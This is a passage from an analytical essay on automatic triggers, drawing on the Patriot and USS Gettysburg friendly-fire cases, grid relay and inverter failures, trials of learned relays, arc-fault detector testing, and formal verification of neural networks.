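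The sources disagree about whether Patriot was tracking the aircraft itself or a phantom missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile, and Hawley's 2007 report says the same. In Hawley's later account, Patriot tracked a phantom missile and the aircraft happened to be nearby. The difference affects the remedy, because tighter criteria might exclude a misclassified aircraft but would not exclude a phantom that seemed to move just like a ballistic missile.

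In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposed a mechanism that could reconcile the two descriptions. When two similar radars illuminate the same aircraft, one may receive an echo of the other's pulse and register the extra delay as extra distance. Radio waves travel about 30 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond, and a radar halves the round trip to get the range, so a delay of that length would place a "ghost" some 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. At certain altitudes and radar spacings, the ghost's apparent speed and descent would match those of a ballistic missile. This remains a hypothesis. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, said that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the failures.

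### Where the investigators placed the emphasis

The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance throughout the campaign and identified three main shortfalls. One was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had resolved to fix it. Another was that air-defence systems exchanged information poorly, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

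Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led an assessment of the shoot-downs for the Army, put more weight on decisions made years earlier about automation, training and the role of the crew. A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews had followed their training.

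These explanations are mostly compatible. A working IFF, narrower criteria or a better air picture might each have saved the Tornado, so which one investigators call the main cause depends partly on what their own organisation could change. The British summary lists five of the RAF board's twelve recommendations. These five include research into the Tornado's IFF and closer coordination of airspace, but not narrower Patriot criteria. The software belonged to the US Army, and the board instead recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

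### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, among some 60 Patriot fire units. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes eleven engagements. The proportion of engagements directed at friendly aircraft can be written as

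share = (F × e) / (F × e + H × d)

where F is the number of friendly sorties, e the chance that a sortie leads to a false engagement, H the number of hostile missiles and d the chance that the batteries engage each one. With two errors in 41,000 sorties, e is 1 in 20,500, or about 0.005%. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, so d is 1. The share is therefore 2/(2 + 9), or 18%.

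The error rate is even smaller when counted per observation. If every fire unit had observed every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million observations and one error for every 1.23 million. The real number is unknown, but the Defense Science Board also thought there were millions of possible observations.

The 18% share is high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles. At the same error rate but with 900 hostile missiles, the two false engagements would have been 0.2% of the total. With nine missiles, a 1% share would have required a false-trip rate of about one in 451,000 sorties, a 22-fold improvement. The same trigger can therefore be acceptable in one war and unacceptable in another. An authority approving a trigger, whether its rule is written or learned, needs to know how many harmless events the trigger will encounter for each harmful one.

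Two accidents are too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent random events, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The 41,000 sorties include flights after that decision, so even this interval is probably unreliable, and the rate while the batteries were free to fire must have been higher than two in 41,000.

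The count also leaves out near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Investigators who start from wreckage can establish how a trigger came to fire on a friendly aircraft, but not how often it almost did. We also can't tell from the 2003 cases whether a learned classifier would have done better, because nobody ran one on the same flights.

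### What readable criteria contributed

The readable criteria did little to prevent either accident. Hawley found that Patriot's automated engagement logic had already misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it, so crews could go on believing that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile. The developers and testers assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but they never tested this assumption.

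The warning came from test results, which could be understood without reading the criteria. If a learned classifier had made the same mistakes in those tests, the Army would have had the same warning. Its failure to act is evidence more about the organisation than about the form of the rule.

A reviewer could have noticed before the war that the criteria were broad, but they were broad so that Patriot would be less likely to miss an unfamiliar type of anti-radiation missile. To see the danger, the reviewer would have had to imagine a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF descending towards a battery. Traceability and structural coverage would not have helped. They can show that a program implements its criteria faithfully, but a program that did so here would still have fired on the Tornado.

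The criteria were more useful to the investigators. The RAF board could compare them with the Tornado's flight profile and establish that the aircraft met them as it began to descend. The board could also explain why the criteria were so broad and suggest narrowing them based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. An engineer could then have drafted a tighter rule and checked on paper whether it excluded the Tornado's descent while still covering those missiles. The board's published summary contains no new thresholds, so its suggestion would have been only a starting point for a repair.

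Readable criteria helped less with the F/A-18. If interference created a false track, the mistake arose before the classification criteria were applied, so studying them would not have revealed its source. But the written logic for automatic mode did explain why the order to ready the launchers caused a launch.

The evidence therefore favours readability more as an aid to diagnosis than as a means of prevention. But the sample is biased. If an engineer once read a draft of Patriot's rules and removed a dangerous clause, there was no accident for a board to investigate, so we cannot tell from two crashes how many others such reading prevented.

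### If the classifier had been learned

No board investigated a learned classifier, so we can only infer what each could have established about one. Suppose Patriot had used a frozen neural network trained on recorded tracks of missiles and aircraft. With a full recording of the network's inputs, the RAF board could have replayed the Tornado's approach and changed one input at a time, such as adding an IFF reply or making the descent shallower, to see which changes altered the classification.

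The board could also have examined the training data. If the data contained anti-radiation missiles from all over the world but few friendly aircraft with silent IFF, the board would have reached much the same explanation as it actually did. But it could not have listed every flight profile that the network would treat as a missile. It could have recommended better data, but not a specific rule change whose effects an engineer could work out in advance. Someone would have had to retrain the network and test it again on both friendly descents and hostile missiles.

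The RAF board could have found its other seven contributory factors even if the Patriot's computer had classified targets with a neural network instead of readable rules. Those factors were the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew.

Much the same is true of the Defense Science Board's findings on IFF, shared information and automatic operation, although its lack of data would have been a greater handicap. An investigator can reason about what a written rule would do with a range of plausible inputs, but needs something very close to the original inputs to reproduce a network's mistake. The Army could still have explained how the order to ready the launchers led to the F/A-18 launch, because that part of the sequence happened outside the classifier.

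### Crews as supervisors

The crew were supposed to prevent any false trip that the rule and its tests did not. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whose makers could tolerate a high risk of error because the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot worked lower down, among aircraft and other clutter. Hawley describes its algorithms as "brittle", meaning that they could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. The Army began to rely on automatic mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Much of the engagement logic was thus used in an environment with far more friendly aircraft than the one it was designed for.

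As Patriot became more automated, its operators went from controlling engagements to supervising a computer that did so. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's assessment, described the new job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. Hawley argues that it is harder than it looks, because an operator must stay alert for hours while nothing happens and then, within seconds, understand a confusing situation and decide whether to overrule the computer.

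The Army had prepared its crews badly for this. After 1991 it cut their training and assigned less experienced people, although supervising a complex system called for more expertise. It trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its own board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

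This weakens a common argument for approving a fallible trigger, that a person can step in when it goes wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 100 false identifications and the designers expect the operator to catch 95 of them. If a tired operator who trusts the screen catches only 20, the number of false engagements rises from 5 to 80 without any change in the classifier. The operator's assumed catch rate needs testing as much as the classifier does, with realistic crews and problems they haven't been warned about.

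The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control. Hawley supported that in 2007 but was less optimistic by 2017, when he questioned what "adequately trained" could mean for such a job. He still thought automatic operation was necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm a crew trying to approve each launch. More human control reduces the risk of firing on friendly aircraft only when the crew has enough time and information to use it well.

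### What changed afterwards

The Air Force adopted the simplest remedy, allowing Patriot units to fire only with its specific authority. But a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain that authority, and in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no further ballistic missiles needed intercepting, so the restriction caused no missed trips.

The Army made more considered changes over the next few years. It changed the chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which would take over engagement decisions from two-person crews in vans. A large software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the problems seen in Iraq.

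When the Army tested this update in 2006, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent. Hawley thought poor preparation of the test crews made the results hard to interpret, because an error might come from the software, the crew's training or both. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the updated system than the existing standard provided. Even so, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

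Part of the reason was procedural. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. But the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. The process apparently could not delay approval when the crew was unable to do the job, though any approval process that treats the crew as a safeguard should be able to.

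By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. He also reported that training had not become much longer, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The Red Sea, 2024

Not all later friendly-fire incidents are relevant to automatic triggers. According to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), US Central Command attributed the loss of an F-16 on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear from that explanation whether automation was involved.

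The Navy has published much more about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The ship mistook two returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. Both crew members of one jet ejected and survived, and the missile aimed at the other narrowly missed. The investigation summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shoot-down to a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion in the strike group. It mentions no equipment faults.

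The investigation describes several failures aboard the USS Gettysburg. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the ship's IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, but the crew believed both were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people aboard had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

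Most of the blame still went to the commanding officer. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. After the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

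The investigation separates the equipment faults from the crew's mistakes, but the two were connected. Faulty IFF and Link 16 left the crew without evidence that the jets were friendly. The crew did not know about the faults, so they treated the missing evidence as a reason for suspicion. The Patriot crew had drawn a similar conclusion from the Tornado's silence. On the Gettysburg, however, the commanding officer decided to fire, so the case is evidence about people's reliance on automated identification, not about a trigger that fires by itself.

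## Protective relays and arc-fault breakers: failures of set rules and trials of learned ones

Nobody approves or vetoes a relay's trip on the power grid, because the relay often has to act in a fraction of a second. Grid accidents therefore show how written rules perform without the human decisions that complicate the Patriot and Gettysburg cases.

### A relay that took heavy load for a fault

A distance relay measures the voltage V and the current I at one end of a transmission line and divides them to get the impedance, Z = V/I, in ohms. Each kilometre of line adds about the same impedance, so during a short circuit Z indicates the distance to the fault. If the fault is close enough, the relay trips.

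Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line and trips at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and usually waits a fraction of a second. Zone 3 is a backup in case another relay or breaker fails. According to the US energy regulator FERC's order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), Zone 3 typically covers the relay's own line and more than the full length of the longest line beyond it. It waits one or two seconds so that relays nearer the fault can act first.

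The weakness of this rule is that heavy load also raises the current and lowers the voltage. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has a zone 3 reach of 110 ohms. The relay also measures the angle θ between voltage and current, which is about 80 degrees for a fault on this line and nearer 30 degrees for heavy load. Zone 3 forms a circle on a diagram of resistance and reactance, and at angle θ the circle extends to

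110 × cos(80° − θ) ohms

Normally the line carries 1,000 amperes at 199 kilovolts per phase, and the relay measures 199 ohms, well outside the circle. If the current rises to 2,400 amperes while the voltage sags to 85% of normal, the relay measures 70.5 ohms. The circle extends to 70.7 ohms at 30 degrees, so the relay trips an intact line.

Reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields instead of doing work, makes this worse because more of it widens the angle. At 45 degrees the circle extends to 90 ohms, and 1,880 amperes at the same low voltage would be enough to cause a trip.

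At 16:05:57 on 14 August 2003, a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis-Star line in Ohio, although the line had no fault. Several other lines had already failed after touching trees, and their load had shifted onto Sammis-Star. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and its reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. Investigators concluded that the relay had worked as designed.

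Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays with similar settings. Each trip pushed load onto the remaining lines, where other relays had the same weakness. The blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

Investigators were certain that the relays had greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though the relays did not start it. If the relays had not tripped them, the overloaded lines might have held for 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. Even 15 minutes might have let operators cut off some customers and keep power on for the rest, though nobody could calculate how long each line would have lasted.

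### Checking the other relays

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, then had transmission owners check their other relays for the same weakness. NERC's *Protection System Review Program* (2006) gives the results for lines of 200 kilovolts and above. Owners reviewed the zone 3 settings at 10,914 line terminals and found that 2,182 (20%) did not meet the new criteria. NERC and its regions accepted technical exceptions for 297. Of the remaining 1,885 terminals, 1,520 needed only new settings, 287 needed new equipment, and owners dealt with the other 78 by disabling the function or by other means. A second review, of relays other than zone 3, found problems at 2,530 of 11,499 terminals.

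After one blackout, engineers identified thousands of relays with a similar weakness, most of which had not yet caused any trouble. This is better evidence than the Patriot accidents that readable rules can help prevent failures, but it does not show that each relay would have tripped wrongly or that finding them prevented a particular blackout. Engineers also needed the first blackout to know what to look for.

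FERC made the criteria mandatory in 2010 by approving a standard called PRC-023-1. It offers owners thirteen ways to set a relay. Under the first, the relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a load lasting about four hours. Engineers calculate this with the voltage at 85% of normal and an angle of 30 degrees, so the zone may extend no further at that angle than

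Z = 0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.5 × I_rated)

where V is the voltage between phases. If the imaginary line has a rating of 2,000 amperes, the limit is 56.4 ohms. Its relay extends to 70.7 ohms at 30 degrees and fails. Cutting the overall reach from 110 to 87 ohms brings that figure down to 55.9 ohms, and the relay passes.

The calculation also shows how much coverage the new setting gives up. Suppose the relay's own line has an impedance of 40 ohms and the next line 56 ohms. The old setting covered both lines with some margin, but the new one covers the first line and only 84% of the second. If the second line's own protection fails during a short circuit near its far end, this relay may not detect the fault. The engineer can see which stretch has lost its backup and arrange another.

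The owners could have tested learned relays by feeding each one the same overload and recording whether it tripped. If a calculation shows that a conventional distance relay won't trip at 150% load, the relay also won't trip at any lighter load with the same voltage and angle, because a lighter load has a higher impedance and lies further outside the trip circle. A learned relay that responds correctly at 150% load might still respond incorrectly at 130%.

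### Solar inverters that misread the frequency

Some triggers on the grid follow a written rule, but the rule depends on a measurement that few outsiders can inspect. Inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels to alternating current for the grid, have protective triggers of this kind. The manufacturer writes the software that estimates quantities such as frequency.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. The one at 11:45 a.m. lasted about 42 milliseconds. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar generation, although the fault had not cut off any solar plant.

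About 700 megawatts of the loss came from inverters set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or less. They calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, but the grid normally runs at 60 hertz and its true frequency never fell below 59.867. Another 450 megawatts, approximately, came from inverters that paused because the voltage was low. A further 100 megawatts or so tripped on overcurrent protection, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

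A sudden shift in the voltage wave can produce such a misreading. An inverter estimates frequency from how fast the wave advances. If the wave slips back by Δφ degrees during a measurement lasting T seconds, the apparent frequency falls by

Δφ / (360 × T) hertz

A slip of 10.8 degrees in 10 milliseconds looks like a drop from 60 to 57 hertz. Real inverters filter their measurements in more complicated ways, but 10 milliseconds is less than one cycle at 60 hertz, which gives them little data to filter.

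The written standard was part of the problem. A table in PRC-024-2, which covers generator protection, listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less. Many manufacturers misread this as requiring their inverters to trip. NERC's interpretation was that a generator may trip beyond the limit if necessary to protect its equipment, and it recommended a review to make this clear.

Manufacturers found the fault by replaying recorded waveforms from the event into their inverters. One model calculated a frequency close to its 57-hertz trip setting. Investigators could use the same method on a frozen neural network, so readable logic gave them little advantage in diagnosing the fault, though it helped more with the repair. The manufacturer and the grid operator agreed that the inverter should trip only after the frequency had stayed too low for five seconds or too high for two. A distortion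 lasting a few hundredths of a second cannot meet either condition, whatever its shape. Retraining a network on distorted waveforms would not ensure this for shapes missing from the training data.

The local utility and the grid operator identified eleven losses of solar generation during faults between August 2016 and May 2017. Similar events continued, though not necessarily for the same reason. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, lists four in 2024, each with a loss of between 532 and 1,046 megawatts of solar, wind and battery output.

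### Protection settings in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, reports the conclusions of a panel of 49 experts, published in March 2026. The panel found that oscillations, weak voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generators disconnecting in Spain all contributed, with no single cause. The voltage rose quickly and more generators disconnected in a cascade, the first in continental Europe to involve rising voltage.

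Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* reports that some protection settings allowed generators to switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, too close to normal operating voltages. A generator could therefore follow its rule and still add to the cascade. Other generators may not have followed their rules, since T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* lists stricter adherence to disconnection and protection settings among the final report's recommendations.

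Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had earlier recommended a review of overvoltage settings in the networks that connect generators, to prevent "incorrect disconnections". The operator was responsible for the grid's voltage, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the generators' equipment. But the panel, whose leaders came from grid operators that the blackout had not affected, also thought protection settings should be investigated.

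In Ohio and in Spain, a setting that made sense for one piece of equipment could endanger the grid when many others tripped at about the same time. Planners have to put all the settings into a model of the grid and simulate the cascade to find this danger, because one relay's rule doesn't reveal it. A rule such as "disconnect at 440 kilovolts" is easy to include if the owner reports it correctly. A learned trigger would require a working copy of the trained network and a simulation detailed enough to supply all its inputs.

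### Why inverters weaken fixed settings

The growth of solar and wind power gives engineers a reason to try learned relays despite these difficulties. A conventional generator can feed a short circuit with several times its normal current, which makes the fault easy to detect. The inverters used with solar and wind power limit their current to protect their electronics. *The future of electrical power grid protection*, by Bobcek, Bencsik and colleagues, puts an inverter's fault current at only 1.1 to 1.5 times its rated current, which can be hard for an overcurrent relay to distinguish from heavy load.

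The overcurrent relay in the first section had a pickup of 400 amperes and would trip in 0.30 seconds at 4,000 amperes. If it protected a line supplied only by a group of solar plants with a full output of 350 amperes, a short circuit would draw between 385 and 525 amperes. No pickup current works well for this line. With the pickup at 400 amperes, the relay would never trip at 385 amperes and would take 2.6 seconds at 525. With the pickup at 300 amperes, it would trip after 4.5 seconds of normal full output.

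Power may also flow in either direction as the sun and wind change, so a setting that works in the morning may not work in the afternoon. The waveform can still contain signs of a fault, such as an imbalance between phases or an abrupt change in the current. A neural network could learn to combine these signs.

However, another written rule may work where one threshold fails. A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. Its rule is still readable and does not depend on an unusually large fault current, although protecting a long line this way requires communication between the two ends. A fair trial of a learned relay would compare it with the best written rule, not just with an overcurrent relay under conditions where overcurrent relays fail.

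### What the trials measured

*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 119 studies, published between 2020 and 2024, on detecting, classifying and locating faults. Many of the studies reported high accuracy, but most used simulated data. The simulations often left out background noise and ordinary switching, which are among the most likely causes of a false trip.

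Of the studies, 23.5% gave no performance measure beyond general statements about accuracy. Even a precise accuracy figure can mislead. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so a relay that never trips scores 99% on a test with 100 faults and 9,900 harmless events. Few studies reported the computing time or hardware their methods needed, so it is often unclear whether the methods could run on a relay.

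A few groups went further. One used recordings from the Finnish grid, though it had fewer than 200 real events. Tran used a small neural network to correct a conventional distance relay's estimate of where a fault had occurred, training it on 2,136 simulated cases from a 118.5-kilometre line in Vietnam and replaying faults through a commercial relay. The average error fell from 0.92% of the line's length to 0.42%, a reduction of about 600 metres. The correction is useful to a repair crew and leaves the conventional relay in place. But of the 19 studies on locating faults in transmission grids, only one included a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real equipment responds to a simulated grid.

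In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025), the same research group (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues) then examined what happens when measurements are missing. They simulated 9,023 short circuits on a 90-kilovolt grid with eight relays, each recording three voltages and three currents 6,400 times a second. They cut the recordings into overlapping 50-millisecond windows and trained two small networks, one to sort each window into one of ten fault types or "no fault" and the other to estimate the fault's position along the line.

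They scored the first network with F1, which combines precision P, the share of its detections that are right, with recall R, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. For the second network they used the average error in position, as a percentage of the line's length.

| Available measurements | F1 for fault type | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.990 | 7.8% |
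| No currents | about 0.990 | 13.4% |
| No voltages | about 0.990 | 20.6% |
| One phase missing | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8% |
| Central substation missing | about 0.99 | 15.9% |
| 400 samples a second | 0.985 | 8.2% |
| 100 samples a second | 0.894 | 14.7% |

Losing every current measurement hardly affected the network's classification of faults, but losing a single phase lowered its score by 12 to 14%. Oelhaf and colleagues think the network relied on relationships between the three phases. An engineer can tell from the formula Z = V/I that a distance relay needs both voltage and current, and can write a rule to block it when either is missing. The network's weak point was hard to predict, so the researchers had to find it by experiment.

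The paper does not state clearly whether the researchers retrained the networks for each case of missing data or used the original ones. If they retrained them, the scores measure how much information the remaining sensors contain. Only scores from the original networks would show what happens when a sensor fails without warning, and so test a frozen relay in service.

The tests cover the analysis of a fault after it begins, not the decision to trip, and faults are far more common in them than in everyday operation. About 39% of the 207,506 windows contained at least part of a fault, while a real line may go months without one. A relay that checked a new window every 5 milliseconds, as in this data set, would make about 17 million decisions a day, almost all on a healthy line. Even if it wrongly reported a fault in only one window in a million, it would make about 17 such errors a day. The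 windows overlap, so these errors would probably come in clusters, and a designer could require several detections in a row before tripping. Still, an F1 score of 0.99 on this data set gives little idea of how often the relay would cut off a healthy line.

If one relay at each of the 10,914 terminals in NERC's review tripped falsely once in ten years, the grid would have about three false trips a day. For a relay that makes 200 decisions a second, one false trip in ten years is one error in 63 billion decisions.

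### A fast relay in the laboratory

The clearest advantage of a learned relay so far is speed. Conventional relays often average measurements over a cycle or more, which takes at least 20 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid. In *Training system for AI assisted micro-PMU gradient protection*, Bencsik, Conka and colleagues built a prototype in 2026 whose network has only eight hidden neurons. It instead computes the probability of a fault from four inputs: the current's rate of change, its size, the sum of the three phases and any dip in voltage.

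The researchers simulated a low-voltage grid, converted the signals into real voltages and fed them into the device. They trained it on normal operation with load switching, on distorted waveforms, and on faults between one phase and the ground. In the fault test they describe, the device's output changed about 90 microseconds after the fault began. Two industrial relays in the same laboratory took 21 to 25 milliseconds to trip, and one of them took 13 milliseconds just to sense the fault.

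The comparison overstates the prototype's advantage because the prototype had no breaker attached. A mechanical breaker takes tens of milliseconds to open, so with one attached, the prototype would remove only part of the total delay. The full benefit would require a solid-state breaker, which Bencsik and colleagues plan to add.

A decision this fast also rests on very little data. The equipment updated its simulated signal 24,000 times a second, or once every 42 microseconds, so in 90 microseconds the current had taken only about two new values. Starting a motor or switching on a transformer can also change the current abruptly. The researchers included load switching in the training for this reason, but they reported no rates of false or missed trips. Without those rates, we can't tell whether the network recognises faults or just reacts to any sudden change.

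The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, draws on reports in which owners of relays in service record each misoperation, its cause and the corrective action. Engineers from the region review the reports every quarter. The region's annual number of misoperations trended downwards from 2016 to 2024. This count doesn't give an error rate, but it covers mistakes that relays made on a working grid, in whatever conditions arose. The learned relays in these trials have no comparable record.

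### Arc-fault detectors

Learned triggers have come further in arc-fault detectors than in protective relays. An electric arc forms when current jumps a gap, for example at a loose terminal or through damaged insulation. It can start a fire while drawing less current than a kettle, so an ordinary circuit breaker may not react. An arc-fault detector checks for the irregular current and high-frequency noise that an arc produces, but vacuum cleaners and light dimmers can produce similar signals. In solar systems, the inverter's switching also creates noise.

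Huawei sells solar inverters with arc detection that it markets as AI-powered, and Texas Instruments promotes a microcontroller with a neural-network accelerator for the same task. It is hard to tell from such labels how much of the trip decision is learned. Makers of household breakers seldom publish their detection logic, so a buyer usually cannot tell whether a breaker uses written rules, a neural network or both.

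The product standards do not require the buyer or the laboratory to know how a device detects arcs. UL 1699 covers arc-fault breakers in American buildings, UL 1699B covers detectors for solar systems, and IEC 63027 is the international standard for solar. All three rely on type tests, in which a laboratory creates arcs and checks that the finished product interrupts them within set limits. Under UL 1699, the laboratory also runs appliances that produce arc-like currents to check whether the breaker trips when it should not, and combines some of them with a real arc to check whether they prevent the breaker from detecting it. A product that uses a neural network can be tested as easily as one that uses a written rule, because the tests do not require traceability or structural coverage.

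As with the overcurrent relay, though, a tester can conclude more from a result when the rule is known. Suppose a detector is written to trip whenever the noise stays above a fixed level for a tenth of a second. In the laboratory, it trips on an arc with a noise reading of 1.3 but not on a dimmer with a reading of 0.7. The fixed level must lie between those readings, so the detector will trip on any sustained noise above 1.3 and on none below 0.7. Only the range in between remains uncertain. If a network that takes in the whole waveform responds the same way in both tests, the laboratory has learned only how it responds to that arc and that dimmer, and a quieter dimmer with an unusual waveform might still trip it.

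The rule also helps the tester choose the hardest cases. With 30 types of appliance, there are 4,525 ways to run one, two or three types at once, and a list of 40 tests would cover less than 1% of them. If only noise matters, the tester can measure each appliance and try the noisiest combinations. With a network, there may be no such way to rank combinations from easy to hard, so it could fail on two quiet appliances that nobody thought to test together.

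Developers may also fit the network to the test. A rule with three adjustable settings is unlikely to pass 40 varied tests unless it captures something real about arcs. A network with 10,000 parameters could instead learn peculiarities of the laboratory's cables or of the appliances on a published list. A laboratory could reduce this risk by adding secret appliances that it changes each year.

Testers cannot always trust written rules either. A commercial detector may combine several measurements in secret logic, and a laboratory that does not know the rule cannot extend its results to other cases. For an outside tester, secret logic can be almost as opaque as a network, although the manufacturer can still read it. Certification also did not prevent the Blue Cut inverters from misreading a distorted wave. US electrical rules required solar plants to use inverters certified under a product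 standard, UL 1741, whose tests drew on requirements for small generators on local distribution lines. NERC found that those requirements conflicted with the needs of the high-voltage grid.

As more learned detectors are sold and used, they could eventually provide the field evidence that learned relays lack, but mainly about false trips. Households notice when the lights go out for no reason, and solar plant owners notice lost output. A missed arc often leaves no trace unless it starts a fire, which may destroy evidence of what the detector did.

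## What can be proved about a neural network

However many appliances a laboratory tries on an arc-fault detector, each test covers one input. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the claim to prove is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

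A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It either proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time.

### A proof by hand

A very small network can do the job of a differential relay. Let a and b be the currents entering and leaving the equipment, as multiples of the rated current. The network has two rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

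h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

score = h₁ + h₂

The relay trips if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never trips while both currents are between 0.8 and 1.2.

The simplest method works out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference a − b lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.4. Adding the two ranges gives a score between 0 and 0.8. Since 0.8 is above the threshold, these interval bounds don't prove that the relay can't trip. They don't prove that it can trip either, because a score of 0.8 would require a to exceed b by 0.4 while b exceeded a by 0.4. The method treats the two units as independent, although only one can be positive at a time.

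Splitting the problem into cases recovers this connection. If a is at least b, then h₂ is 0 and the score is a − b, which is at most 0.4. If b is at least a, then h₁ is 0 and the score is b − a, which is also at most 0.4. These cases cover every input in the region, so the relay cannot trip there.

Proving that the relay acts on a fault is easier. If a is between 0.8 and 1.2 and b is between 0 and 0.2, then a − b is at least 0.6. This fixes the state of both ReLUs, so the engineer can use interval bounds to prove, without splitting, that the score is at least 0.6. But if the engineer widens the healthy range to 0.7 to 1.3, the first property becomes false. Currents of 1.3 and 0.7 are a counterexample, with a score of 0.6.

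### Why larger networks are hard

Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n of them may have 2^n combinations to check, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Better methods avoid checking most of these combinations, but probably not on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case.

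The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate that clause:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause is 1; if all three are 0, the clause is 0. The network adds up all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra units rule out inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

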